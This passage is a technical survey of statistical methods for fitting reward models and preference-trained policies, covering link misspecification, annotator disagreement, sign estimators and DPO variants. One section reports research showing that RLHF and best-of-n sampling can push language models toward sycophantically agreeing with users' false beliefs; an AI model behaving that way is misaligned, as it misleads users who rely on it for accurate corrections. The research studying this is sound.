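Suppose t = 1, a = 1 and W is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the predicted gap is 0 or 2. The average loss is 0.41 if the annotator picks the better response and 1.41 if the annotator picks the worse one. Always predicting a gap of 1 would lower these losses to 0.31 and 1.31.

Removing W leaves a·t, the index of the weight vector aβ. So for every candidate, some multiple of β does at least as well. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, if no feature is redundant, the best candidate is a multiple of β. The multiple is positive because the better response wins a majority of comparisons at every gap.

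*Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gives conditions under which assuming the wrong noise distribution changes only the scale of the estimated weights, though Ruud considered his key assumption too restrictive for general use. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extends the result to arbitrary links and to a broad class of estimators similar to maximum likelihood.

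The main examples are elliptical distributions, whose density is constant along ellipsoids of the same shape. They include the normal distribution and some with heavier tails, such as the multivariate t. Multiplying a normal vector by an independent random scale factor also gives an elliptical distribution. This would describe comparisons in which some pairs of responses differ much more than others, but the pattern of differences is the same.

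### Root-n estimation of the maximum score direction

Liu and colleagues, in their paper on root-n maximum score estimation, use this argument to replace the maximum score objective with a smooth one. They assume that the choice probability depends only on t and crosses one half at t = 0, that the condition above holds, and that feature differences fill a region around the origin. The loss must be strictly convex and always decreasing. If fourth moments are also finite, the estimator converges at the root-n rate and has a normal limit, so the ordinary bootstrap works.

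The logistic, probit and pseudo-Huber losses qualify. The hinge loss doesn't, because it has straight segments, so several directions could tie. The squared loss doesn't either, because it penalises very confident correct predictions. Excluding it is stricter than necessary for finding the direction, since *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* notes that ordinary least squares estimates the direction at the root-n rate when the features are elliptical.

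Liu and colleagues simulated two correlated features with normal, t and Laplace distributions. With normal features, the maximum score estimator's typical error fell from 21 degrees at 250 observations to 14 at 1,000. The typical error with the logistic loss fell from 11.6 degrees to 5.8, halving as the root-n rate predicts when the sample quadruples. Across all designs and losses, 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true direction 93% to 95% of the time.

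These simulations used logistic noise, so they don't test the logistic loss under a wrong link. The probit loss does have the wrong link here, and its reported error at 1,000 observations is 4.7 degrees. This is hard to explain because logistic training reaches the efficiency bound for this design, which works out to about 5.8 degrees, and the probit error is below it.

The root-n rate is consistent with Horowitz's slower minimax rate, which applies to the worst case under the median restriction. A common link rules out that worst case because the noise distribution can't vary among comparisons with the same t.

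The median restriction doesn't imply Liu and colleagues' assumption about t, although they suggest it does. In the earlier example with equal weights on accuracy and style, the better response wins 90% of the time when accuracy differs more, but only 60% when style does. Because the features here are independent and normal, logistic training weights each one in proportion to its correlation with the choice. When accuracy differs more, the choice follows the accuracy difference with a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and is uncorrelated with style. When style differs more, the choice follows the style difference with a margin of only 0.2. Style therefore gets a quarter of the weight of accuracy, and the direction is 31 degrees off, compared with 26 for rank correlation. Logistic training converges to this direction at the root-n rate, so its margin of error would look small even though the direction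 is wrong.

### Checking the condition on text features

Many text features can't satisfy the condition exactly. A flag such as "contains a code block" can only differ by −1, 0 or 1 between two responses, so its average difference can't keep rising in proportion to the reward difference t. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has a code block, the length difference is normally distributed, and a code block adds as much reward as one standard deviation of the length difference. If t is measured in units of that reward, the average flag difference is 0.76 at t = 1, 0.96 at t = 2 and 0.995 at t = 3.

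When the features don't satisfy the condition, the size of the error depends on how far the link is from logistic, but the error may be small even when the link is very different. In this example, if the better response wins 90% of the time regardless of the reward gap, logistic training gives the code block 1.15 times its proper weight relative to length. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) derives a limit on this kind of error for ordinary least squares.

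Internal states of language models may come closer to meeting the condition. If the reward spreads its weight over thousands of loosely related coordinates, each index is a sum of many small terms, and such sums tend to be close to jointly normal. This argument does not apply to a reward that depends mainly on a few coordinates. Pukdee and colleagues could have checked this with their linear rewards on Llama's internal states, but they did not.

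A developer can check this condition by sorting the comparisons by their fitted index and plotting the average of each feature difference against it. Curved plots suggest that the condition fails, but straight ones are only partial evidence that it holds, because it concerns the true index rather than the fitted one. It's therefore worth repeating the plots with a direction from an estimator that learns the link. If the two directions differ by more than sampling error, logistic training has probably found the wrong one.

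Checking only the logistic model's fit is less reliable. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies logistic models of risk, shows that refitting the weights can absorb part of a link error when the average features at a given score vary nonlinearly with the score. A test designed to separate link errors from errors in how the model uses the features can miss the part that remains. When the data include binary features or interactions, an error in how the model uses the features can also look like a link error.

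### Skewed differences

Suppose one extra fact and one extra paragraph are each worth one point. The better response wins 80% of the time at a gap of one point and 90% at a gap of ten. Most pairs differ by one fact or one paragraph, but in a tenth of the pairs that differ in length, one response is ten paragraphs longer. In the one-point pairs, a response with an extra fact wins as often as one with an extra paragraph, so if the same link applies to both, facts and paragraphs must have equal weights. Logistic training instead gives a fact a weight of 1.39 and a paragraph a weight of 0.80.

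With a weight of 1.39 per paragraph, the predicted gap in the ten-paragraph pairs would be 13.9, so the model would predict that the longer response is almost certain to win. The longer response loses 10% of the time, and each of those choices would add 13.9 to the loss. Shrinking the weight lowers the total loss, even though the model then fits the more common one-paragraph pairs badly. Randomising the order of responses makes the differences in length symmetric about zero, but some are still ten times as large as others.

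### A reward gap with the wrong sign

Errors in the fitted reward can also change which kind of response it favours on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts that contain a user's false belief. It shows that light training shifts a policy towards agreeing with the user if responses that agree have a higher average reward than responses that correct the belief.

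In their counterexample, responses a and b agree with the user while c and d correct the mistake. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and annotators choose as follows:

| Comparison | Probability that the agreeing response wins |
|---|---|
| a against c | 0.414 |
| a against d | 0.126 |
| b against c | 0.356 |
| b against d | 0.980 |

The average log-odds, weighted by how often the reference model produces each response, favour agreement by 0.316. But the closest Bradley-Terry model gives agreement an average reward 0.066 lower than correction.

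No reward with any common link fits the choices in this example, so the wrong link is not the only problem. Response b usually beats d, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. The direction of the annotators' bias also depends on how it is measured. Agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, but their average log-odds of winning are positive because b is nearly certain to beat d.

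A wrong link can reverse the sign of a difference in average reward even without any cycle. As in an earlier example, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 under another link can produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 under a logistic link. Suppose the correcting response always has the middle reward, while an agreeing response has the lowest reward 80% of the time and the highest 20% of the time. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 10, agreement averages 2 and correction averages 1. Logistic training fits every probability perfectly with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5, so under the learned rewards agreement averages 0.5 and correction averages 1.

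Shapira and colleagues prove that the fitted reward gap is positive if the average log-odds exceed

ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the model's average error in the probabilities for agreeing against correcting responses, and all these probabilities, true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 0.02 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, an average of 0.22 is enough. In the counterexample the average error is about 0.17 and one probability is 0.98, so the threshold is nearly 9. Near-certain choices make the guarantee weak.

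The sign also matters in practice. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

### Is getting the order right enough?

Sun and colleagues consider it sufficient for a reward model to rank responses as the true reward does, a property they call order consistency. They assume that annotators are more accurate when the reward gap is larger, but not that the link is logistic. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators also agrees with the true reward.

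The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove requires the model to agree almost perfectly with the annotators' choices. For example, the model must agree with them 99.5% of the time to guarantee that it ranks at least 70% of pairs correctly, and that 70% drops by the share of pairs on which annotators are less than about 97% accurate. In the cases Sun and colleagues work through, annotators are right only 67% to 84% of the time, so no model could agree with the annotators' choices that often.

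A more general argument relies on classification calibration. If the predicted gap can be set separately for each pair, the expected logistic loss is lowest at log(P/(1 − P)), which is positive exactly when P is above one half. The link then doesn't matter for the ranking, and even the median restriction is enough. But a reward model's gaps can't be set separately, because they must add up along chains of responses.

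Despite this constraint, the order is right in one important case. Suppose the reward can take any value for each response, and annotators compare independent draws from one language model, which writes response j with probability π_j. At the best fit, each response i satisfies

Σ π_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ π_j P(i beats j),

where both sums run over all responses and a response ties with itself. The left side rises with r_i, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate. Under a common link, a response with a higher true reward has a higher win rate against every opponent. Logistic training therefore gets the order right for each prompt, whatever the common link is.

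This can fail if annotators compare some pairs much more often than others. Suppose the link is the earlier one of 60%, 80% and 90%. Response y has reward 2 and annotators compare it directly with a baseline of reward 0, so its fitted reward is 1.39. Response x has reward 3, but only a chain of three comparisons connects it to the baseline, each with a gap of 1, so its fitted reward is 3 × 0.41, or about 1.22. Logistic training therefore ranks x below y.

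Even with independent draws, a restricted model can get the order wrong, because changing its weights to fit one pair also changes its predictions for others. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for a broad range of models no useful guarantee can hold for every dataset. Suppose everyone prefers one of two responses, but the responses are so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A model that scores every response zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, close to the best model's loss of about 0.688, but it fails to rank the pair, which the best model ranks correctly.

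That proof uses a worst case built on nearly identical responses, where a wrong ranking may do little harm. It shows that a low logistic loss doesn't guarantee a good ranking, not that logistic training usually ranks badly. Mohri and Zhong recover a guarantee for models that separate every pair by a minimum margin, but acknowledge that a continuous model can't maintain that margin if its preference between two responses changes gradually with the prompt. They also prove that logistic training is consistent on a finite set of pairs if every choice is certain and the model can rank every pair correctly, though human choices are rarely that predictable.

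Guarantees for linear rewards depend on the details of the model. The bounds for linear models in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) change with the limit placed on the weights. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov that, when the set of allowed classifiers may be wrong, the hinge loss is essentially the only substitute for counting errors that remains consistent. The link therefore still matters for a linear reward, even with order consistency. The logistic loss can still find the right direction, but it requires a common link and a condition on the features that developers can check.

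## When annotators disagree about the reward

Annotators who want different things can break the common-link restriction even if each follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Such disagreement seems common. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, traced most disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, rather than simple noise.

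Preference datasets usually pool choices from many anonymous people. If d_i is annotator i's own reward gap between a and b, the pooled choice probability is

P(a beats b) = E[σ(d_i)],

where the average runs over annotators. If everyone has a gap of 1, a wins 73% of the time. If half the annotators have a gap of 5 and the other half a gap of −3, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 52% of the time. No single link can turn an average gap of 1 into both probabilities.

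A common link survives if opinions vary in the same way on every pair. The pooled probability is then E[σ(t + ε)], where t is the average gap and ε is an annotator's deviation from it, and this is one increasing function of t. But people presumably agree more about arithmetic than about jokes. With linear rewards, the variation depends on the features almost by construction. If annotators' weights are normally distributed with mean β̄ and covariance C, and each annotator's own noise is standard normal, then

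P(a beats b) = Φ(β̄·X / √(1 + XᵀCX)).

Pairs that differ on a controversial feature are therefore noisier, which is the kind of dependence that misleads the rank correlation estimator.

### A majority for the worse response

Suppose response a is better than b by 1 for 70% of annotators and worse by 3 for the other 30%. The average advantage of a over b is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Yet a wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6% of comparisons, so logistic training gives it a reward 0.10 higher than b's.

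*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that the harm has no upper limit. If the minority loses 30 instead of 3, the average gap falls to −8.3, but *a* still wins 51.2% of the time, because people who already reject *a* almost every time can't lower its win rate much by disliking it more.

Calling response a worse assumes that averaging is the right way to combine people's rewards. Aouad and colleagues appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about choice under risk. Averaging also requires a common unit for different people's rewards, which the calculation above gets by assuming that every annotator has the same logistic noise. Under that assumption, someone who chooses consistently because they read carefully counts as having strong preferences.

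### Logistic training as a Borda count

When the reward function is flexible and annotators compare independent draws, logistic training ranks alternatives by average win rate. Social choice theorists call this ranking the Borda count. When annotators disagree, it may not match the ranking by average reward.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of annotators who judge summaries:

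| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Annotators prefer the medium summary to each of the others 50.3% of the time, so logistic training ranks it first, even though its average reward is the lowest.

The ranking can also depend on how often annotators see each response. In another of their examples, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward and narrowly beats the first, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common, logistic training ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest. More data would not help,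 because changing the mix of responses changes the Borda count itself.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for three political groups from the answers. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was every group's second or third choice. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the winner.

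### The sign estimator

The sign estimator selects the reward that correctly predicts the most choices, so for a linear reward it is the maximum score estimator. Aouad and colleagues add a condition under which it finds the direction of the average reward even though annotators disagree.

The condition is symmetry: for every pair, the deviation ε of an annotator's gap from the average gap is as likely to take any value as its negative. Write g(t) = E[σ(t + ε)] for the pooled probability at an average gap of t. Since σ(−ε) = 1 − σ(ε), and ε and −ε have the same distribution,

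g(0) = E[σ(ε)] = E[σ(−ε)] = 1 − g(0),

so g(0) is one half. Because g is increasing, response a wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher. The median restriction therefore holds for the average reward, however much the spread of opinions varies between pairs. Normally distributed tastes, the usual assumption in economics, are symmetric.

Annotators' deviations from the average gap between two responses' rewards have to be symmetric. It isn't enough for the deviations in each response's reward to be symmetric on their own, which is how Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for general rewards. Suppose three equal groups of annotators deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on response a, and by 0, 1 and −1 on response b. Both sets of deviations are symmetric, but the gaps deviate by −1, −1 and 2. If a and b have the same average reward, a wins only 47% of the time. This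 problem doesn't arise for linear rewards, because the assumption then covers the whole weight vector.

The two-type example also violates symmetry, because 70% of annotators have a gap 1.2 above the average and 30% have a gap 2.8 below it. The majority picks a, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as logistic training.

For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that with high probability the angle between the estimate and the average direction is at most of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Besides symmetry, the proof assumes that feature differences are bounded and have positive density around zero, and that in every direction at least a minimum share of annotators have weights close to the average. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes usually have convergence rates that worsen as features are added. The sign estimator avoids this by estimating only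 the average direction, although the constants in its bound still depend on the number of features.

### How logistic training reweights people

Logistic training can miss the average direction even when tastes are symmetric and the features are normal, which would guarantee the right direction under a common link. Let annotator i have weights β_i. At the logistic optimum w,

E[X σ(w·X)] = E[X σ(β_i·X)],

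where the right-hand side averages over pairs and annotators. If X is normal with mean zero and covariance S, integration by parts (Stein's lemma) gives E[X σ(v·X)] = E[σ′(v·X)] · S·v for any fixed v. Applying this to both sides and cancelling S leaves

E[σ′(w·X)] · w = E[m_i β_i], with m_i = E[σ′(β_i·X)].

Logistic training therefore finds a weighted average of people's tastes. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the weight m_i is the average variance of annotator i's choices, so decisive people get less weight than hesitant ones. As someone's preferences become stronger, m_i shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of β_i, so their contribution m_i β_i levels off at a nonzero value. Aouad and colleagues mistakenly write that it falls to zero.

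In one example with two features, which we can call accuracy and style, half the annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and style a weight of −1, while the other half give them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so style shouldn't matter. But logistic training scales the weights of the more decisive first group by 0.141 and those of the second by 0.207, so their opinions on style no longer cancel. The learned reward gives style 0.23 times the weight of accuracy, which puts it 13 degrees away from the direction of the average weights.

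### A test with simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 personas chosen from more than 2,500 "digital twins" based on 500-question interviews with real people. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and had it estimate the probability that this person would prefer one response to another. The 43,834 pairs of responses came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a weight vector to each persona, using 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of gpt-oss-20b, and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the ground truth.

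With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimate and the true average was 63 degrees for logistic training and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The sign estimator ranked 8% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 12–13% for logistic training. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 41 degrees would misorder 23% of pairs. Most of the remaining error must therefore lie in directions in which actual responses differ little.

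The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward to each, even though that method uses information about which choices came from the same person. The grouping method improved on ordinary logistic training with two groups, but its performance declined with three or five.

When Aouad and colleagues multiplied the variance of tastes by 12, the angles rose to 74 and 50 degrees, so the sign estimator's error was still about a third smaller, as it had been with the original tastes. If this advantage came only from disagreement, we would expect it to grow, so part of it may come from the fitting procedure.

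The personas are simulated by language models and may disagree less than people do, or about different things. The simulated choices also follow an exactly linear reward with logistic noise. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where it also reports more accurate predictions than the standard method.

### What no method can recover from pairs

Without symmetry, pairwise choices may contain no information about which response is best on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this for a fixed list of responses when each annotator makes one comparison. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is log 99, about 4.6.

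Suppose 18.7% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Response a then beats any other response with probability

0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 0.50.

Every comparison is a fair coin flip, so the data can't distinguish a from the other responses. But a has an average utility of 0.187, and each of the others has 0.081. When the list of responses is long, any method will almost certainly fail to identify a in some cases.

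Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person and a long list, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6. This assumes that every annotator's link is known to be logistic, so the obstacle is disagreement alone. The ratio depends on where utility is zero, so it is a guide to how methods compare more than a measure of harm.

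Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It trains a policy that no other policy within the divergence budget beats more than half the time. The proof uses straight lines to bound the logistic curve. If U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k, then

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ k · (U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)).

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so the left side is at least zero when x is the Nash policy and y is the best policy. The best policy's utility is therefore at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's.

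Logistic training has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on divergence, its distortion is at most D², or 5.5 in this example, and for large k it is at least about k, which is twice the optimum. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. This happens when annotators mostly compare a and b with a third response that the reference model almost never produces. The rewards of a and b then reflect how often each beats the third response, while the policy can in practice produce only a or b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when annotators compare responses drawn from the reference model, which is closer to common practice.

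### Data that reveal more

A linear reward can avoid this impossibility, at least in principle. For a small feature difference X, σ(β_i·X) is close to 1/2 + β_i·X/4, so the pooled probability is close to 1/2 + β̄·X/4, and the average weights can be identified without assuming any symmetry. In the two-type example, if both gaps shrink to a tenth of their size, 70% of annotators gain 0.1 from response a and 30% lose 0.3. Response a then wins 49.5% of the time, so most comparisons favor the other response, which has the higher average reward. But distinguishing 49.5% from an even split takes over 40,000 comparisons, and the argument assumes that every annotator's link has the same slope at zero.

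Pairwise comparisons still can't reveal how much people disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies what anonymous choices identify about the distribution of tastes. If half the annotators have weights β and the other half −β, every pair splits evenly, as if everyone were indifferent. Forced choices add to the ambiguity because people who see a tie must still choose one option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses when one can separate these hidden ties from lasting differences between people.

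Asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses removes the first ambiguity. If half the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2, then with logistic noise the annotators pick the three responses 44%, 12% and 44% of the time. Indifferent annotators would pick each response a third of the time. Three-way choices would also help in the example from Gölz and colleagues, where people would pick response a from a set of three 38% of the time.

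Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights. This holds if tastes are independent of the features, very large weights are rare enough, and the features of all the responses vary continuously around zero. Many varied pairs from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

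In an experiment, they simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each user a single choice between short phrases. Their method sorts users into types and trains a policy for each. They then measured how often the best policy for each type ranked that type's preferences correctly:

| Data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
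| Three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but results were still far worse than with known types. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, which may explain part of the gain.

The theorem assumes logistic noise for every annotator. If the shape of the noise is unknown, adding a third option can make the ranking ambiguous. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) shows that different rankings of three or more options can produce the same choice probabilities under quantile restrictions, such as the median restriction.

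Response times are another source of information. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator accumulates evidence as a random walk whose average speed is the reward gap, and chooses when the walk reaches a threshold. The choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, but people with strong preferences decide faster. In the two-type example, the minority would take about 35% less time on average.

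Echenique and colleagues derive a function of response time whose expected value equals the annotator's reward gap when the function is multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the choice. Averaging these signed values over many annotators therefore estimates the average gap, even if each person makes only one choice and opinions are skewed. The method assumes that all annotators share the same threshold, which it estimates from the response times. This assumption seems optimistic when annotators compare long responses, because they spend most of the time reading and read at different speeds.

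### Keeping or dropping the common link

With symmetric tastes, dropping the common link helps little when the dataset is small but can remove most of the error when it is large. In the example with accuracy and style, logistic training stays 13 degrees off however many comparisons the developer collects. The maximum score estimate has a standard deviation of about 13 degrees at 1,000 comparisons and 1.3 degrees at a million.

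Dropping the link assumption does more harm when the reward isn't linear, because majority preferences then don't identify how far apart the rewards are, which training with a limit on divergence depends on. Keeping the assumption seems better for factual questions, where annotators mostly want the same thing, but is harder to justify for jokes, politics or style.

Skewed opinions require different data, because a small group with strong objections can lose every majority vote whether or not annotators share the same choice link. Recording which choices came from the same person is probably the easiest improvement. Shirali and colleagues show that even two choices per annotator allow an approximate correction to DPO.

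## Neural reward models and policies trained without a fixed link

A neural reward model learns its features along with its weights, so the choices can't identify a direction for the weights. Doubling every feature in the last layer and halving its weights leaves all rewards unchanged, and so does swapping two hidden units together with their connections. The choices can identify only the function that the network computes. If all comparisons share a link and the reward gaps are varied enough, the functional-equation argument described earlier shows that the choices determine this function up to one positive factor and a constant for each prompt. Neither the factor nor the constants affect a policy trained within a divergence budget, so a developer can also learn the policy directly, without first estimating the reward.

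### What learned features cost

Learning features takes data even when the link is known. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the reward lost by always picking the response that a trained network scores highest. For a reward with k derivatives and d inputs, the bound shrinks with the number of comparisons n like

n^(−k/(3(d + 2k))).

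With k = 2, halving the bound takes 512 times as many comparisons for two inputs and about two million times as many for ten. If annotators almost always have a clear preference for the best response, the 3 in the exponent falls towards 1, and halving the bound with ten inputs takes only about 128 times as many. A prompt and a response have far more than ten inputs, so this bound gives almost no guarantee for language models. Reward models presumably work because real rewards have a simpler structure than the worst case.

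A reward model can also have a low prediction error on the reference model's responses and still produce a bad policy, because training multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, which studies a network that learns from noisy scores, not comparisons. For example, suppose 99.9% of the reference model's responses have a true reward of 0 and the rest have a true reward of −2. A reward model scores the first group correctly but gives the second group a score of 8. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.32, yet with a fixed penalty of β = 1 the trained policy produces the bad responses 75% of the time.

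### Reading the reward off the best policy

Kallus avoids a separate reward model by using the formula for the best policy. As derived earlier, this policy π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Taking logarithms for two responses a and b to the same prompt and subtracting removes the normalising constant, which leaves

(r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β = log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)).

The reward can therefore be inferred from its best policy. For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have probabilities of 0.121, 0.188 and 0.691 under the best policy. The log probability rises by 0.44 from the first response to the second and by 1.30 from the second to the third, so the second reward gap is about three times the first.

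Call the right-hand side t*. The choice probability is then

P(a beats b) = F(β·t*) = Ψ(t*),

where Ψ is the choice link F with its horizontal axis rescaled. Nobody knows β in advance, because it is the penalty at which the true reward exactly uses up the divergence budget. This does no harm, since F is unknown anyway and Ψ absorbs β.

Kallus next assumes that some setting θ of the language model's weights produces π* (realizability). Each setting has its own index t_θ, defined by the same difference of log ratios with π_θ in place of π*. The preferences therefore follow a single-index model with an unknown link and an index determined by the policy. (For divergences other than Kullback–Leibler, another increasing function replaces the logarithm.) Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the special case that assumes a logistic Ψ and fits θ by maximum likelihood.

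After training, the developer rescales the learned log ratios to use the full budget, which removes errors of scale. Kallus measures the error that remains after the best rescaling and the best shift for each prompt, and proves that the policy's probabilities differ from the optimal ones by at most a constant times this error. The constant can be large. In the Kullback–Leibler case, it grows with the largest factor by which either policy raises the probability of any response, the same amplification that Higuchi and colleagues warn about.

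### Three ways to train the policy

Kallus adapts three of the classical estimators. All of them replace the linear index β·X with t_θ.

The profiled method uses Cosslett's likelihood. It computes the index t_θ for every comparison, fits the best monotone curve to the choices by pooling adjacent violators, and holds that curve fixed while it updates the policy by gradient steps on the likelihood. It then repeats the process with recomputed indices and a refitted curve. The fitted curve is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the training code has to interpolate between the steps to get a usable gradient.

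The orthogonalised method replaces the monotone curve with Klein and Spady's local average. For a language model, Kallus computes this average over a rolling store of recent indices and choices. The likelihood doesn't fix the sign of the index, so after training the developer checks whether the index correlates positively with the choices and flips its sign if it doesn't.

The ranking method maximises AUC, like Han's estimator, and needs no estimate of the link.

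For the last two methods, Kallus proves rates that depend on how flexible the policies are. Let p be a number such that covering all the candidate indices to within an error of e takes about exp(e^(−p)) representative indices. A class with few effective parameters has p = 0, while the class of functions of four inputs with two derivatives has p = 2. Leaving out logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Method | Error when p = 0 | Error when p = 2 |
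|---|---|---|
| Profiled | Goes to zero, no proven rate | Goes to zero under further conditions, no proven rate |
| Orthogonalised | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| Ranking | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/12) |

At p = 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons with the orthogonalised method and 4,096 times as many with ranking. The true difference may be smaller, because both figures come from upper bounds and the ranking figure also relies on converting one measure of flexibility into another. The orthogonalised method also has to estimate the link, but the resulting error is negligible if the link is smooth enough, for the same reason as in the linear case.

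The rates require a stronger condition than identification does. If some curve predicts the true index well from a rival index, a straight line must predict it nearly as well. This excludes policies whose reward gaps are close to, for example, the cubes of the true gaps. The condition involves the true index, so a developer can't check it for a real network.

### Comparing pairs with pairs

For gradient training, Kallus starts from the mirrored AUC described earlier, in which two comparisons i and j are concordant when s_i + s_j > 0. For a policy, the predicted gap s is a difference of log ratios:

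s = log(π_θ(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π_θ(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

Replacing the all-or-nothing count with a logistic loss gives pairs-of-pairs DPO, shown here next to ordinary DPO:

- Ordinary DPO minimises Σ log(1 + e^(−s_i)), summed over comparisons.
- Pairs-of-pairs DPO minimises Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i + s_j))), summed over all pairs of comparisons in a batch.

The change takes a few lines of code. A batch of four comparisons gives 16 terms. Four of these combine a comparison with itself, and the other twelve are six distinct pairs, each counted twice.

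Kallus warns that the ranking theorem does not apply to this version, since the theorem concerns the exact AUC. The difference matters because the logistic loss brings the logistic link back. Take two comparisons in which response a wins with probabilities P and Q, and let t and u be their indices. If a wins both, s_i + s_j is t + u, and if it loses both, the sum is −(t + u). The expected loss from these two cases is lowest when

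t + u = log(P/(1 − P)) + log(Q/(1 − Q)).

If a wins only one of the two, the sum is t − u or u − t, and the expected loss is lowest when t − u equals the difference between the same two log-odds. Both conditions hold when each index equals its own log-odds, which is the target of ordinary DPO.

If the link isn't logistic, log-odds don't add up along chains of responses, so neither loss can reach this target, and minimizing either one gives a compromise. The two compromises can be very similar. In the earlier example, where the link is 60%, 80% and 90% at gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the true ratio of the example weight to the fact weight is 0.67. When all three kinds of pair are equally common, logistic training gives 0.76 and the pairs-of-pairs loss gives 0.75.

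Kallus suggests linking the two objectives through known results on surrogate losses. If the logistic ranking loss is within ε of its minimum, the AUC is within about √ε of its maximum and the index is within about ε^(1/4) of the truth. But in those results, the minimum is the lowest loss any function could achieve, including functions that aren't differences in reward. If the link isn't logistic and the gaps are varied enough, no reward reaches that minimum, so the bound never falls to zero however much data the developer collects.

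### Two simulated tests

Kallus tested the methods with an adjustable link. In the first experiment it is

½σ(4(t − s)) + ½σ(4(t + s)),

where t is the reward gap and s is a shift. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and the better response wins 88% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 98% at a gap of 1. At s = 1.5 it wins only 51% and 56% of the time at those gaps, but 94% at a gap of 2. Annotators who add s to the value of whichever response they see first would produce this link if the order were random.

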